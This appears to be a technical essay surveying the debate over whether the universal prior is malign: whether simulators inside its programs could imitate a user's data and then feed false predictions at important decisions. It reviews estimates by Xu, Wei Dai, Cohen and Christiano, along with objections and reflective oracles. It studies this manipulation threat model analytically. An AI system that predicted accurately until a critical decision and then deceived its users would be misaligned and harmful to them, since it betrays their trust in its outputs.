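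Similarly, a program that predicts what someone will type next might simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Describing the universe probably takes fewer bits than describing the Earth, since the universe began in a simpler state. But the program also has to specify where in the universe the person's keyboard is, which could take very many bits. A program that simulates the other universe might be shorter still if that universe has simpler laws and its inhabitants have already located the keyboard.

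Xu estimates how short such a program could be. The rules of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu uses the smallest figure because simulators can concentrate on users whose machine suits them. A starting pattern in an eight-by-eight box of cells takes 8 bytes, and an output rule that reads one cell at long intervals takes about 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

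The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu's evidence is that a 10-cell pattern grows forever and a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in a variant of the game. Neither is close to intelligent life, and Xu doesn't claim to be an expert on the subject.

By contrast, Xu thinks the user's data contain at least a million bytes of information, because they have to show that someone is using M, with a particular universal machine, to make an important decision. That would leave nearly a million bytes for further details that make the simulators care about this decision. Xu concedes that this step may get the reasoning backwards. The step also doesn't favour the simulators on its own, because both kinds of program have to reproduce the same million bytes, and the comparison depends on which kind can do so with fewer bits.

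The simulators have an advantage because they can ignore most of the data in existence. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, simulators can give each one a billion to a trillion times more weight than if they spread their efforts evenly, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this advantage the anthropic update. The pointer in an ordinary program gets no such advantage, because an important camera is no easier to locate than an unimportant one.

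### Wei Dai's comparison

Game of Life universes are very different from ours, which makes the lengths hard to compare. Wei Dai simplifies the problem by giving both universes the same laws, in a comment quoted in Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the user's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. Both are deterministic, and they differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and built a trillion full-scale physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can change crucial events.

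Write K(a) for the length of the shortest program that prints a, and K(b | a) for the shortest that prints b when given a. The two lengths are then roughly

$$\text{original:}\quad K(\text{laws})+K(\text{start}_P\mid\text{laws})+K(\text{pointer to Predictoria}\mid\ldots)$$

$$\text{copy:}\quad K(\text{laws})+K(\text{start}_A\mid\text{laws})+K(\text{pointer to the copy}\mid\ldots)$$

The first terms are identical. The second terms should be similar, because neither program has to describe a civilisation. Adversaria's copying technology and its inhabitants' motives develop from its starting conditions, just as Predictoria's cities do. Any large difference should therefore come from the pointers. If it takes about as many bits to locate one copy as to locate the original, each copy has about as much weight as the original, and a trillion copies together have about a trillion times as much, which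 is equivalent to shortening the program by 40 bits.

Wei Dai adds the condition that worlds like Adversaria must not have much less total weight than worlds like Predictoria. Civilisations that reach Predictoria's stage must therefore be fairly likely to go on to build such copies. Building a trillion copies each makes this condition much easier to meet. If only one civilisation in a million did this, and they chose evenly among worlds like Predictoria, there would still be a million copies for every original on average.

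The comparison assumes that the copies are as easy to locate as the original. Life in Adversaria has to evolve, colonise its universe and then build the copies, so they appear much later in Adversaria's history than the original does in Predictoria's. A late date can take more bits to specify. An arbitrary step among the first 10^100 takes about 332 bits, far more than the 40 bits gained from a trillion copies. But some late dates, such as step 10^100 itself, have short descriptions, and the simulators could choose one of those. An output rule could also start reading at a trigger pattern that never occurs naturally, which would give the simulators as much time as they liked.

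### Can the simulators find the output?

The copies in Wei Dai's version contain the same sensors as the original, but the simulators in Christiano's version have to guess which events in their universe determine the output. Five years after Christiano's post, the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that they can't do this.

Cohen pictures the simulators as patterns on a Turing machine's work tapes. The machine writes on its output tape but never reads it, so nothing on that tape affects the simulators' world, and no experiment they perform can reveal the rule for writing output. In his example, the machine has ten internal states and reads three tapes, each of which shows a 0 or a 1. This makes 10 × 2³ = 80 possible situations, and in each the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 1.5 × 10^38. Even simulators who knew everything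 else about their machine would have no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, so being intelligent would not help them guess the right one.

Christiano agreed that the simulators can't know the output rule but denied that this matters, because the ordinary program also depends on an output rule that few machines have. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a fraction 2^−1000 of output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth, and 2^−600 read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. Simulators who write their message in high-energy events then have an advantage of 400 bits over the camera.

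Christiano expected a gap of this kind because nobody designs a camera to be easy for a Turing machine to read. If the universe were a Game of Life, the camera's data would be in the magnetisation of part of a moving hard drive, and a rule to extract them would need many more instructions. Simulators who understood their own physics could write the data into a single cell over consecutive time steps, or repeat them in many places and formats. He acknowledged that the camera has the advantages of existing earlier in history and in a world where less is going on, but he thought both were minor.

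Cohen also pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1, an equally likely machine writes a 0, so the simulators' message could come out with its bits flipped. Christiano replied that this doesn't reverse the prediction. Suppose the simulators know that the user has seen x, and they encode x followed by a 1 in photons of two frequencies. If the output rule reads the frequencies the wrong way round, the output contradicts the user's data from the first bit, and the program no longer contributes to M's prediction. The only programs that remain are those that read the frequencies as the simulators intended.

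Their next disagreement was about motivation. Most civilisations have more important things to do than write messages to hypothetical users, and Christiano suggested that they could use fewer resources on average by acting with a probability of only 1%. This reduces their weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Cohen objected that acting at random reduces the benefit by the same factor as the resources used, just as someone who wouldn't pay $100 for a pair of shoes wouldn't pay $1 for a 1% chance of getting them. But influence over a prediction isn't proportional to weight. If the simulators' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary ones, they control 99.9% of the prediction. With a hundredth of that weight, they would still control 91%.

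Cohen's argument about ignorance is therefore correct but doesn't settle the matter, because the simulators only need better odds than the camera. He later weakened the argument by pointing out that the simulators know the output is probably simple relative to their world, so writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere makes the output slightly more likely to contain it.

### A third kind of program

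Cohen had a better objection. Simulators gain their advantage by imitating only the data that people use for important decisions. But another program could select the same data and work like M restricted to that data, without simulators who have a motive to deviate. This program and the simulators' program would need the same number of extra bits to single out one camera on Earth, so those bits cancel out. Cohen estimated the remaining bits as follows.

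| What the program has to include | Bits |
|---|---|
| a universe in which agents evolve | 18 |
| an output rule that has printed nothing before they act | 18 |
| agents who guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| agents who decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| agents who later deviate | 5 |
| Total with simulators | 96 |
| The same selection without simulators | 30 |

On these figures, the program without simulators is 66 bits shorter, and its continuation of the data would dominate M's prediction. Cohen was far from certain of these figures. He expected that, after another hour's thought, his estimate for the correct guess would have an even chance of falling between 18 and 150 bits, and his estimate for the program without simulators an even chance of falling between 18 and 100. During the discussion he reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves the program without simulators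 51 bits shorter.

Christiano thought the comparison was unfair to the simulators. A program that can search many universes for important decisions could instead search them for patterns that civilisations have built to be found. He thought it extremely likely that such patterns are easier to describe than important decisions. Cohen's preliminary view was that the two descriptions differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also noted that the 15 and 5 bits in the table together amount to assuming that only one civilisation in a million tries to manipulate users. He found this surprisingly low but not indefensible.

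By this point Christiano and Cohen agreed that the answer depends on how many bits each description needs. Neither had a way to work this out, and their estimates differ by much more than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu attributes to the anthropic update. Christiano's 400-bit gap was only an illustration, so it isn't evidence against Cohen's table, which also consists of guesses.

Their remaining disagreement was about whether deviating would be suicidal. Cohen assumed that users run the simulators' program and stop it after a wrong prediction, so most civilisations that tried to influence the output would do so to keep their world running. The 5 bits in the table mean that 31 out of 32 such civilisations never deviate. Christiano answered that nobody runs all these programs and the user only reasons about M in the abstract, so there is nothing to switch off. But then the simulators' choices have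 to affect the user's reasoning somehow, and Christiano expected many people to see this as the main point of disagreement.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument. He reasoned that M handles evidence correctly, so if M gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners may interfere, we should too, and there is no manipulation to worry about. In April 2025 he said he had partly changed his mind after talking to other researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat, at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

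He was persuaded by a feature of M that he now considers a mistake. A person who uses M to make predictions knows that the data come from a sensor attached to a predictor, but M gives such data no more weight than data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, an example Wyeth credits to Vanessa Kosoy. An ordinary program therefore needs bits to point to an inhabited planet and then to a robot or a brain on it. Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in worlds where someone makes decisions, so a program that contains them needs no extra bits for most of this pointer. The concept of intelligence also takes few bits to specify once the program contains a universe full of intelligent beings.

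This makes the user's own existence as a predictor look like evidence for Adversaria. Wyeth compares the reasoning to an argument for God's existence: it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the world and takes an interest in us. He had expected Occam's razor to rule out both arguments. He now believes M gives the Adversaria argument more weight than a person should, because a person already knows that predictors are part of the world.

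Wyeth still has many reservations. For the argument to work, Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there naturally. A program that described intelligence directly could use that description to find the predictor in Predictoria and leave Adversaria out. Life also has to evolve fairly quickly, because pointing to a late date makes the program longer, a problem Wyeth attributes to Abram Demski. The inhabitants need a great deal of computing power, and they have to care very much about influencing universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other simulators whom they can't easily predict.

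Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. Whether beings in computable worlds can reason about each other in this way is a separate question from how long their programs are. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that M isn't malign in practice.

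A commenter under his post suggested that the right decision theory would protect the user. Simulators have a reason to interfere only if it changes what the user does, so they would not try to influence a user who was certain to ignore them. Another commenter replied that a user can't choose to ignore the simulators without first identifying them. Any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that model comes from the prior, so the simulators' influence would look to the user like ordinary beliefs about the world.

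### What happens if nobody intervenes

Wyeth also argues that the simulators' share of the weight shrinks over time. A program in which they intervene at a particular moment drops out of M's predictions if that moment passes normally. Suppose the simulators' programs start with 90% of the weight, divided equally among ten possible moments of intervention. After five uneventful moments, half of that weight is gone, and the simulators have 82% of what remains. After nine they have 47%, and after the tenth they have none.

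There may be many more than ten such moments, but they can't stay frequent, because each program has to specify when the intervention happens and few moments have short descriptions. Of the first million moments, for instance, at most 1,023 can have descriptions shorter than ten bits. Wyeth therefore thinks Predictoria's inhabitants would eventually learn that they aren't in this kind of simulation. But description lengths grow very slowly, so fear of Adversaria might influence them for many years, especially around important events.

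Wei Dai had already described a way for simulators to avoid this loss. After an intervention, they can stop the simulation and reuse the computer to start a new one, based on a Predictoria in which nothing has happened yet. Some simulations would then always match the data so far, and he concludes that their combined weight need not fall relative to the real Predictoria's.

This can't work forever. M's weights are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1, so the programs for later interventions must share the weight that the earlier ones leave. If a million-byte program generates Predictoria's data, which is the size Xu has in mind, then by the bound for deterministic sources M gives at most eight million of the actual bits a probability below one half, however often the simulators restart.

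The simulators can do a lot of damage with eight million bad predictions if they can choose when to make them. Christiano argues that if no single decision matters very much, the total harm is limited, because each harmful prediction reduces the simulators' weight. But if a wrong prediction about one decision could be catastrophic, they can predict perfectly until that decision arrives. Collecting more data beforehand doesn't protect the user, because waiting is probably no harder for the simulators than gathering the data is for the user.

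## Can beings inside a program work out what users of the prior will do?

The malign prior argument assumes that simulators can work out a user's data, decisions and responses to predictions. In August 2024, nostalgebraist objected that no presentation of the argument had explained how simulators could do this without being able to compute M.

### The true prior or a stand-in

Christiano and Xu both describe simulators who search other universes for users of M, and nostalgebraist asks what kind of universe these simulators could search. If a user consults M itself, the user's universe contains something that no program can compute, so simulators living inside a program can't simulate that universe. They can simulate a computable universe, but a user there must be relying on a computable stand-in for M.

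As nostalgebraist argues, using a stand-in leaves defenders with two more things to show. First, they must show that the simulators can affect the stand-in. He expects a practical stand-in to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow. Second, they must show that effects on the stand-in carry over to M, since the argument's conclusion is about M. He thinks beings in computable universes can't reason about M well enough to use their influence on it, and have no influence over the faster stand-ins they can reason about.

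The effects on M are easier to show, because M includes the simulators' program whatever their reasons for printing what they print. On the toy machine with four programs, program 110 adds 1/8 to M(011) whether its inhabitants are aiming at a user of M, a user of a stand-in, or nobody. If they match the data of someone who uses a stand-in, M's prediction from the same data will also include their continuation. But they would be unlikely to match that data without some prospect of affecting the stand-in, so defenders of the argument still have to show that the simulators can affect it.

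One commenter thought nostalgebraist was basically correct but preferred to call the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. The commenter said everything depends on how the user got an uncomputable prior, what kind of approximation it is if it is one, and how much anyone else would care about the user's decisions.

### A universe that is computable except for M

Another commenter imagined how someone might come to have the true prior. The universe follows ordinary computable laws until an app appears on somebody's phone. The app takes a string of bits and instantly predicts the next bit from the shortest description of the string. Apart from the app's arrival and its answers, the universe still follows the same laws.

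No program can simulate this universe exactly, but simulators who knew about the app could run the universe up to the user's first question. They couldn't compute the app's answer, but it is only one bit, so they could continue the simulation twice, once with a 0 and once with a 1, and compare what the user does. If they preferred the result of a 1, they would print a 1. They don't need to predict the app's answer, because they are trying to change it.

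Later questions are harder. To influence the next answer, the simulators have to match data that may depend on all the earlier answers, so they have to guess what the app answered. Twenty one-bit answers allow 1,048,576 histories, only one of which is the user's.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem helps simulators work out what users will do, because it implies that M makes at most eight million bad predictions on data from a million-byte program. If the user asks for M's own predictions on a billion bits of such data, simulators who can compute the data can assume that M always gives the correct bit the higher probability, and they will be wrong at most 0.8% of the time.

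If the user asks 1,000 questions, errors fall at random, and every error changes the user's later data, about one attempt in 3,000 gets the whole series right. The simulators would then lose about 12 bits of weight, which is less than they gain if Xu is right that concentrating on important decisions gives them 30 to 40 bits. If they guessed each answer with only 90% accuracy, they would lose 152 bits.

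But if the malign prior argument is correct, the errors would be concentrated in important decisions, because rival simulators would also save their false predictions for those. The theorem therefore gives simulators a good idea of what M predicts on routine data, but a much poorer idea of what it predicts for the decisions they care about.

### A world that simulates its own user

A computable stand-in that works by running programs creates a different problem for the simulators. To work out what it will predict, they would have to simulate the user's universe, including the user's computer and the programs it runs. One of those programs is the simulators' own world, so they would also have to simulate copies of themselves working on the same simulation.

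Nostalgebraist points out that every trip round this loop slows the simulation down, because the simulators' world contains galaxies that have nothing to do with the simulation, the user's universe contains more of them, and the stand-in runs many other programs. Suppose the simulators' world has to run for 1,000 steps to advance its copy of itself by one step, and the user reads its output at step 10^9. The simulation doesn't show the user reading that output until step 10^12 of the simulators' world, when the copy within the copy has only reached step 10^6. By then the output has been on the tape for 999 billion steps, and a monotone machine can't change it.

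Better engineering would shorten the delay but not remove it. Even if the slowdown were a factor of only 1.001, the simulators would still be a million steps late. A factor of 1,000 is also very generous. Xu estimates that a Game of Life universe with simulators needs a program of 128 bits. Schmidhuber's schedule FAST gives a program of that length one step in about 3.4 × 10^38, and any galaxies would slow it down further.

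No other method would always let the simulators predict their next bit before printing it either. If one did, they could print the opposite and make the prediction false. Putnam used the same trick in his argument against computable predictors.

Nostalgebraist allows that the simulators might get round the problem by inferring what the user will do after the point the simulation has reached. He thinks this could work for finding the output channel, because they can guess that a user who has read a channel once will read it again. Deciding what to print would be much harder, because they would have to forecast events in the user's world, probably over an extremely long period.

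Another commenter questioned whether the loop has to exist. A user can reason about the simulators' world without running it, and the simulators can then simulate that reasoning. If the user reasons for a million steps and each step takes 1,000 steps to simulate, the simulators finish in a billion steps without ever having to simulate themselves.

The beings can also avoid the loop when the user does run their world. Since they choose what their world prints, they can insert their planned output into the simulation instead of simulating the copy of their world. They still need time to simulate the rest of the user's world before they print anything. An output rule that waits for a trigger would give them that time, but a user with a limited computer might never run the beings' world long enough to reach the trigger.

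The slowdown argument therefore rules out one way for the simulators to learn about the user, but they have others. None of these shortcuts accounts for the other programs that the stand-in runs. Some of those programs may contain rival simulators, whose plans the first group can't insert by hand because it didn't make them.

### Can one element steer a search?

Nostalgebraist suspects that a more general principle lies behind his objections. Suppose a process searches through a collection that includes you. To steer the search, you have to understand how all of it will go. But if you can do that, he argues, the search is in some sense unnecessary, because someone could delete everything else in the collection and ask you what the search would have found.

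He saw that this was too strong as stated, because approximate knowledge of a search might be enough to control it. The malign prior argument needs this kind of gap, between the power it takes to use M and the power it takes to understand M well enough to control its predictions. He thought such a gap might exist and would be very interesting if it did, but he hadn't seen it discussed in any treatment of the argument.

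To delete the rest of the collection, a user must also know which program to keep. In Levin's universal search, the best factoring program could replace all the others, but the user runs the search because nobody knows which program that is. Similarly, a user of M might consult a program without knowing that it could replace the others, or that anyone lives inside it.

A participant who defended the malign prior argument replied that gaps of this kind are so common that he worried he had missed the point. Almost any problem, including predicting the next bit, has algorithms of very different efficiency. For example, the cut-off predictor with 30-bit programs runs about a billion of them for every prediction, but after a thousand zeros, anyone can tell without running any of them that it will almost certainly predict another zero. The defender accepted one limit on this reply: if a predictor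 wasted no computation, a program inside it could not predict more efficiently.

His main example was a government that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of the experts can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, as well as some of the other experts' weaknesses. The expert can use these guesses to gain influence without building a copy of the government advised by copies of the ten experts.

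Another commenter objected that the other nine can make the same kind of guesses and act on them, so the expert has to reason about all ten to predict the outcome. The exception is when one of them is known to be much better at this than the others, in which case only that one can steer. The defender answered that a single expert who can steer is already an example of what nostalgebraist found hard to imagine. He added that the original version is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and people can play such games well even though they have to think about one another.

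Simulators have one advantage over the expert in that they know exactly how M assigns weight. But they know far less than the expert does about their competitors, of whom there may be infinitely many, and they can't meet any of them.

How much the simulators need to know about other programs depends on their own share of the weight. If programs with 60% of the weight among those that still fit the data print a 1 next, M gives the 1 a probability of at least 60%, whatever the other programs print. Simulators who control that much weight need to know only that they have enough. If they control 5%, the prediction depends almost entirely on other programs. They can't calculate their share exactly, because that would require the value of M(x), so they have to estimate it.

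### Reasoning without simulating

One commenter also replied to nostalgebraist that beings can reason about one another without modelling each other's minds, and gave the example of a group of people who all have to find the volume of the same pyramid. One person knows the height and some of the angles, another knows the areas of all the faces, and everybody knows what type of information the others have. Someone good at geometry can work out who can find the exact volume and who can find only upper and lower limits. If everyone is perfectly skilled, this doesn't require thinking about what the others think. Otherwise, it would require predicting their mistakes, which depend on the details of their minds.

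The commenter suggested that simulators could reason about M in the same way. They would work out which kinds of universe are common, who lives in them, how the inhabitants reason and which simulations they run. They would then choose actions that shift the overall result. The commenter called this speculative and didn't know of any proof that it is possible.

The pyramid case is easier than the real problem, because each person's answer depends only on their own measurements, whereas what one group of simulators prints may depend on what it expects other groups to print. The commenter proposes looking for an outcome in which everyone makes the best move given everyone else's moves, but there may be more than one such outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and reasoning about best moves doesn't determine which they will do.

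In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth raises doubts about coordination between simulators for a similar reason. No computable universe contains an oracle for M, so the inhabitants of different universes may find it hard to reason about each other.

Nostalgebraist also noticed that if the user only considers what civilisations tend to do, a single civilisation gains nothing by deciding to interfere, because the user never looks at that civilisation in particular. The simulators would have to influence the user's beliefs about civilisations in general.

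### Christiano's long scientific project

In an exchange with Michael Cohen three years before nostalgebraist's post, Christiano described how simulators might learn about users. They discover that a Turing machine with perhaps 22 states could produce their physics. From simulating astronomical numbers of civilisations, they know that something like one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. They then devote a tiny fraction of their resources, which could mean a billion billion years of work, to finding out who these users are, which decisions they face and how they connect the prior to their sensors.

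The beings would ideally choose what to print by simulating many civilisations, finding the data on which each one uses its prior, and favouring the cases where the beings have the most influence and care most about the result. Christiano thought they most likely couldn't do all this by simulation, and said that in that case they would replace it with an extremely complex scientific project lasting billions of years.

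People can predict things they can't simulate. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without modelling a single fire. Similarly, the simulators might learn through a long scientific project what kinds of users exist and what those users usually care about.

But simulators have to print a particular user's data without a single error, whereas an insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn. Suppose the data include a million bits that an ordinary program gets right by simulating the user's universe. If the simulators can only forecast each bit with 99% confidence, matching all of them reduces their weight by about 14,500 bits, far more than the 400 bits Christiano used to illustrate the simulators' advantage over an ordinary camera. So they need something close to an exact simulation to match the data. General reasoning is more useful for the parts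 of the user's world that depend on M, such as how the user will respond to a prediction.

They also can't check whether this reasoning is right. They can test a theory about users of computable stand-ins by simulating some of those users, but they can't do the same for users of M. In Christiano's story, they never learn whether their efforts worked, and they keep trying many output channels indefinitely.

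### Influence without precise control

Some kinds of influence require hardly any knowledge of the user. One commenter imagined a simple deterministic universe whose inhabitants can reach its centre by rocket. They leave a plaque there saying that the answer to all questions is SpongeBob, the cartoon character. Aliens elsewhere who simulate this universe and look at its centre will find the plaque, search the rest of the universe for an explanation, and end up watching the cartoon.

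The plaque works only on someone who looks inside the simulated universe. A user who asks M for the next bit of camera data never sees it, because the camera data rule out any program that prints the plaque's message.

The commenter who had pointed out that M is lower semicomputable thought that nostalgebraist's basic argument held up insofar as nobody had described a clear mechanism for precise manipulation through M, but found a vaguer kind of influence conceivable. For example, a civilisation might make its moral standards very clear in case anyone simulating it cares about the preferences of distant strangers.

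## Do small approximation errors stay small when worlds and predictors contain each other?

Simulators who can't compute M have to approximate it. In the 2024 discussion, a defender of the malign prior argument saw no need to ask how. He wrote that the simulators want their approximation to be as good as possible, so a theorist can assume they succeed and treat it as exact. He compared this to judging algorithms by their worst-case running time. The worst case is sometimes far too pessimistic, but there is always a reason, and people who know the field learn to correct for it.

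Nostalgebraist replied that some idealisations are safe and others aren't, borrowing a distinction from perturbation theory, which studies systems that differ from a simple one by a small quantity ε. In a regular problem, the solutions for small ε are close to the solution for ε = 0, but in a singular problem they can look completely different from it, however small ε is.

In the equation x + εx² = 1, a small positive ε shifts the original solution slightly and adds a second one far away. If ε = 0, the only solution is x = 1. If ε = 0.01, there are two solutions, one near 0.99 and one near −101. Solving the idealised equation, with ε = 0, gives a good approximation to the solution near 1 but misses the other, which moves further away as ε shrinks.

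Nostalgebraist's own example was the boundary layer. In a theory of air without internal friction, air slides freely along a wing. With any friction, the air touching the wing sticks to it, and a thin layer of slower air forms. Less friction makes the layer thinner, but it never disappears, and predicting the forces on the wing requires accounting for it.

He suspected that the simulators' errors are a singular problem. The defender agreed that this was the crux, and said he would accept that the malign prior argument fails if he were sure the problem was singular. He thought it probably was not, but he was not extremely confident.

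### Priors inside priors

If simulators could use M itself, there would be a single loop, in which M contains a world that contains M. With approximations, there is a series instead. M contains a world whose inhabitants run an approximation, which has to represent worlds whose inhabitants run a coarser one, and so on. If each inner predictor has less computing power than the one around it, the series must end in something too crude to represent any predictor, such as a guess of 1/2. Nostalgebraist asked whether such a series settles down and whether its errors stay small throughout, but said he had no idea.

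Whether small errors stay small depends on how the worlds react to predictions. Suppose every world in the series follows the same rule, and let p be the probability that the predictor inside a world assigns to a 1. The rule turns p into the actual probability of a 1 in that world, which becomes p for the next world out. The table starts with p = 0.6 in the innermost world.

| The world's rule | Next three levels outwards | Values of p that reproduce themselves |
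|---|---|---|
| print 1 with probability 0.7, whatever p is | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| print 1 with probability 0.35 + p/2 | 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 | 0.7 |
| print the less likely bit | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| print the more likely bit | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |

If p is exactly 1/2, the last two worlds toss a fair coin. The first two rows are regular. In the second, every level halves the error, so ten levels reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The third row is singular. An exact loop would give 1/2, but an innermost guess of 0.500001 leads to the same alternation between 0 and 1 as a guess of 0.6. The outermost value then depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. In the last row, the outermost value depends on the innermost guess, since a guess of 0.4 would produce 0, 0, 0.

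Worlds that react to predictions make up only part of a prior, so the other worlds can limit their effect. Suppose the reacting worlds have 10% of the weight at every level, and the other worlds together give a 1 a probability of 0.7. The overall prediction then always lies between 0.63 and 0.73. Even if all the reacting worlds print the less likely bit, they soon settle on 0, and the prediction settles at 0.63. But the defender can't rely on this in general, because the malign prior argument needs worlds with simulators to have much of the weight when an important decision comes up. If those worlds react sharply to predictions, the errors could grow at such decisions.

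### Coarse models in games

The defender argued that people often solve self-referential problems by using cruder models at deeper levels. His example was a chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. To choose a move, the program has to account for the opponent's replies, which depend in turn on the program's own later moves. It can't follow every line to the end, so beyond a certain depth it models both players as moving at random. This works quite well, and a better guess about the deeper moves works even better.

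Rough guesses work better in chess than they do for the universal prior. Every chess game ends in a result that the rules determine, so even random games played from a position give some information about who is better placed. Programmers can also test a cruder model by letting it play, whereas simulators have no such test for a theory about users of M.

The defender anticipated the objection that chess involves no true self-reference, and added that similar methods usually find equilibria in games where the players move at the same time. Results there depend on the method. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player always chooses the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle through four positions forever. If each replies to the other's average over all past rounds, the averages approach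 half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium. So some crude models can work well even in a fully self-referential problem. The defender claimed only that treating the problem as regular was a reasonable place to start.

### One level up

Nostalgebraist also doubted that the exact version is what it appears to be. If every program has an oracle for M, a universal machine with that oracle generates a new prior, which he thought would not be M.

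He was right, and Putnam's argument explains why. A program with an oracle for M can print a sequence that always continues with the bit M makes less likely. M's probability for the first n bits of this sequence shrinks to zero as n grows, but the new prior gives them at least a fixed positive probability, because one of its programs prints them. The inhabitants of these worlds can consult M, but they can't compute the stronger prior that its user relies on. Giving them an oracle for that prior would recreate the problem, because the prior over programs with the new oracle would be stronger still.

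*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes the same ladder for halting oracles, in which machines at each level can query a halting oracle for the level below. This is also why Solomonoff's method can't predict itself. It has to keep predicting even when one of its hypotheses runs forever, so it needs a halting oracle, and an ordinary halting oracle can't determine whether machines that use one will halt (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015, conference slides).

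### Reflective oracles

An oracle can answer questions about machines that call that same oracle if it may sometimes answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced such an oracle in *Reflective Oracles* to model players in a game as ordinary parts of the world. In their example, two players of matching pennies have each other's source code and unlimited computing power. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, both run forever.

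A question to the oracle consists of a machine T and a fraction p, and asks whether T prints a 1 with a probability greater than p. T may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every question:

$$P(T\text{ prints }1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{yes},\qquad P(T\text{ prints }0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{no}$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may answer yes, no, or at random with any odds. For a machine that always prints a 0 or a 1, this happens only when p is exactly the probability of a 1. For a machine that may run forever, it can happen over a range of p. If T prints a 1 with probability 0.5, prints a 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never prints, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.5 and no for p above 0.7, but may give any answer for p from 0.5 to 0.7.

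An oracle's answers affect what the machines do, so we still need to show that an oracle can obey these rules for all machines at once. The existence proof treats the oracle as a list of the probabilities that it answers yes to each question. This list determines how likely each machine is to print a 1, and those likelihoods determine which lists the rules permit. We need a fixed point, meaning a list that is among the lists permitted when the oracle uses it.

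For a single question, a graph shows why a consistent oracle must exist. The horizontal axis is the oracle's probability q of answering yes, and the vertical axis shows the permitted values of q. The permitted value is 0 or 1 wherever the rules force an answer, and anything from 0 to 1 wherever they don't. Because T's behaviour changes smoothly with q, the graph can switch between 0 and 1 only through a vertical line joining them. The graph therefore has no gaps and must meet the diagonal, where q is itself a permitted value. For infinitely many questions, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that games have equilibria. If the oracle could answer only yes or no, without randomizing, the vertical lines would be missing and the proof would fail.

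### A world that disobeys and a world that obeys

A world can ask a reflective oracle whether that same world will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the world prints a 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, a 1 is more likely than not, so the rules require q = 1, which is a contradiction. If q is above 1/2, they require q = 0, which is also a contradiction. If q is 1/2, the world prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow any answer. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this question with probability 1/2.

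Another world could ask the oracle the same question and do what it says, so that it prints a 1 with probability q. If q is 0, the world never prints a 1 and "no" is correct, and if q is 1, it always prints a 1 and "yes" is correct. A q of 1/2 is also consistent, but 0.7 isn't, because the rules would then require the oracle to always answer "yes". The definition allows all three fixed points.

The world's inhabitants don't choose the outcome either. They might all prefer a 1, but as long as they follow the oracle's answer, they get whatever that answer is. Similarly, in games with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose their moves with a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium,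 some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

### A prior that belongs to its own class

A reflective oracle lets a machine calculate probabilities as well as compare them. The machine compares the probability of the next bit with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and each further comparison halves the remaining range. Twenty comparisons determine the probability to within one millionth. The user therefore knows how accurate the estimate is, which someone estimating M with a dovetailer never does.

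This lets us define a universal prior over machines with a reflective oracle. The online post *Multibit reflective oracles* describes the natural way to do it, with a machine that draws another machine's number at random and runs that machine. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, the paper behind the conference talk, uses such machines to study worlds that contain equally powerful reasoners.

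*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that a mixture of all the probability measures such machines can produce is also one of those measures. The oracle fills in any missing probability, so the mixture's probabilities sum to one. The mixture dominates every measure in the class, including all the computable ones, so it has M's guarantee for computable sources. The worlds it covers can also contain users of the same mixture.

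Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out. A machine can query the oracle to find which bit the mixture makes less likely, then print that bit. By dominance, the mixture's predictions must approach the machine's true probabilities, which would be impossible if the machine kept printing the less likely bit with certainty. So the oracle's answers must become nearly random, and in the long run the machine prints something close to fair coin tosses.

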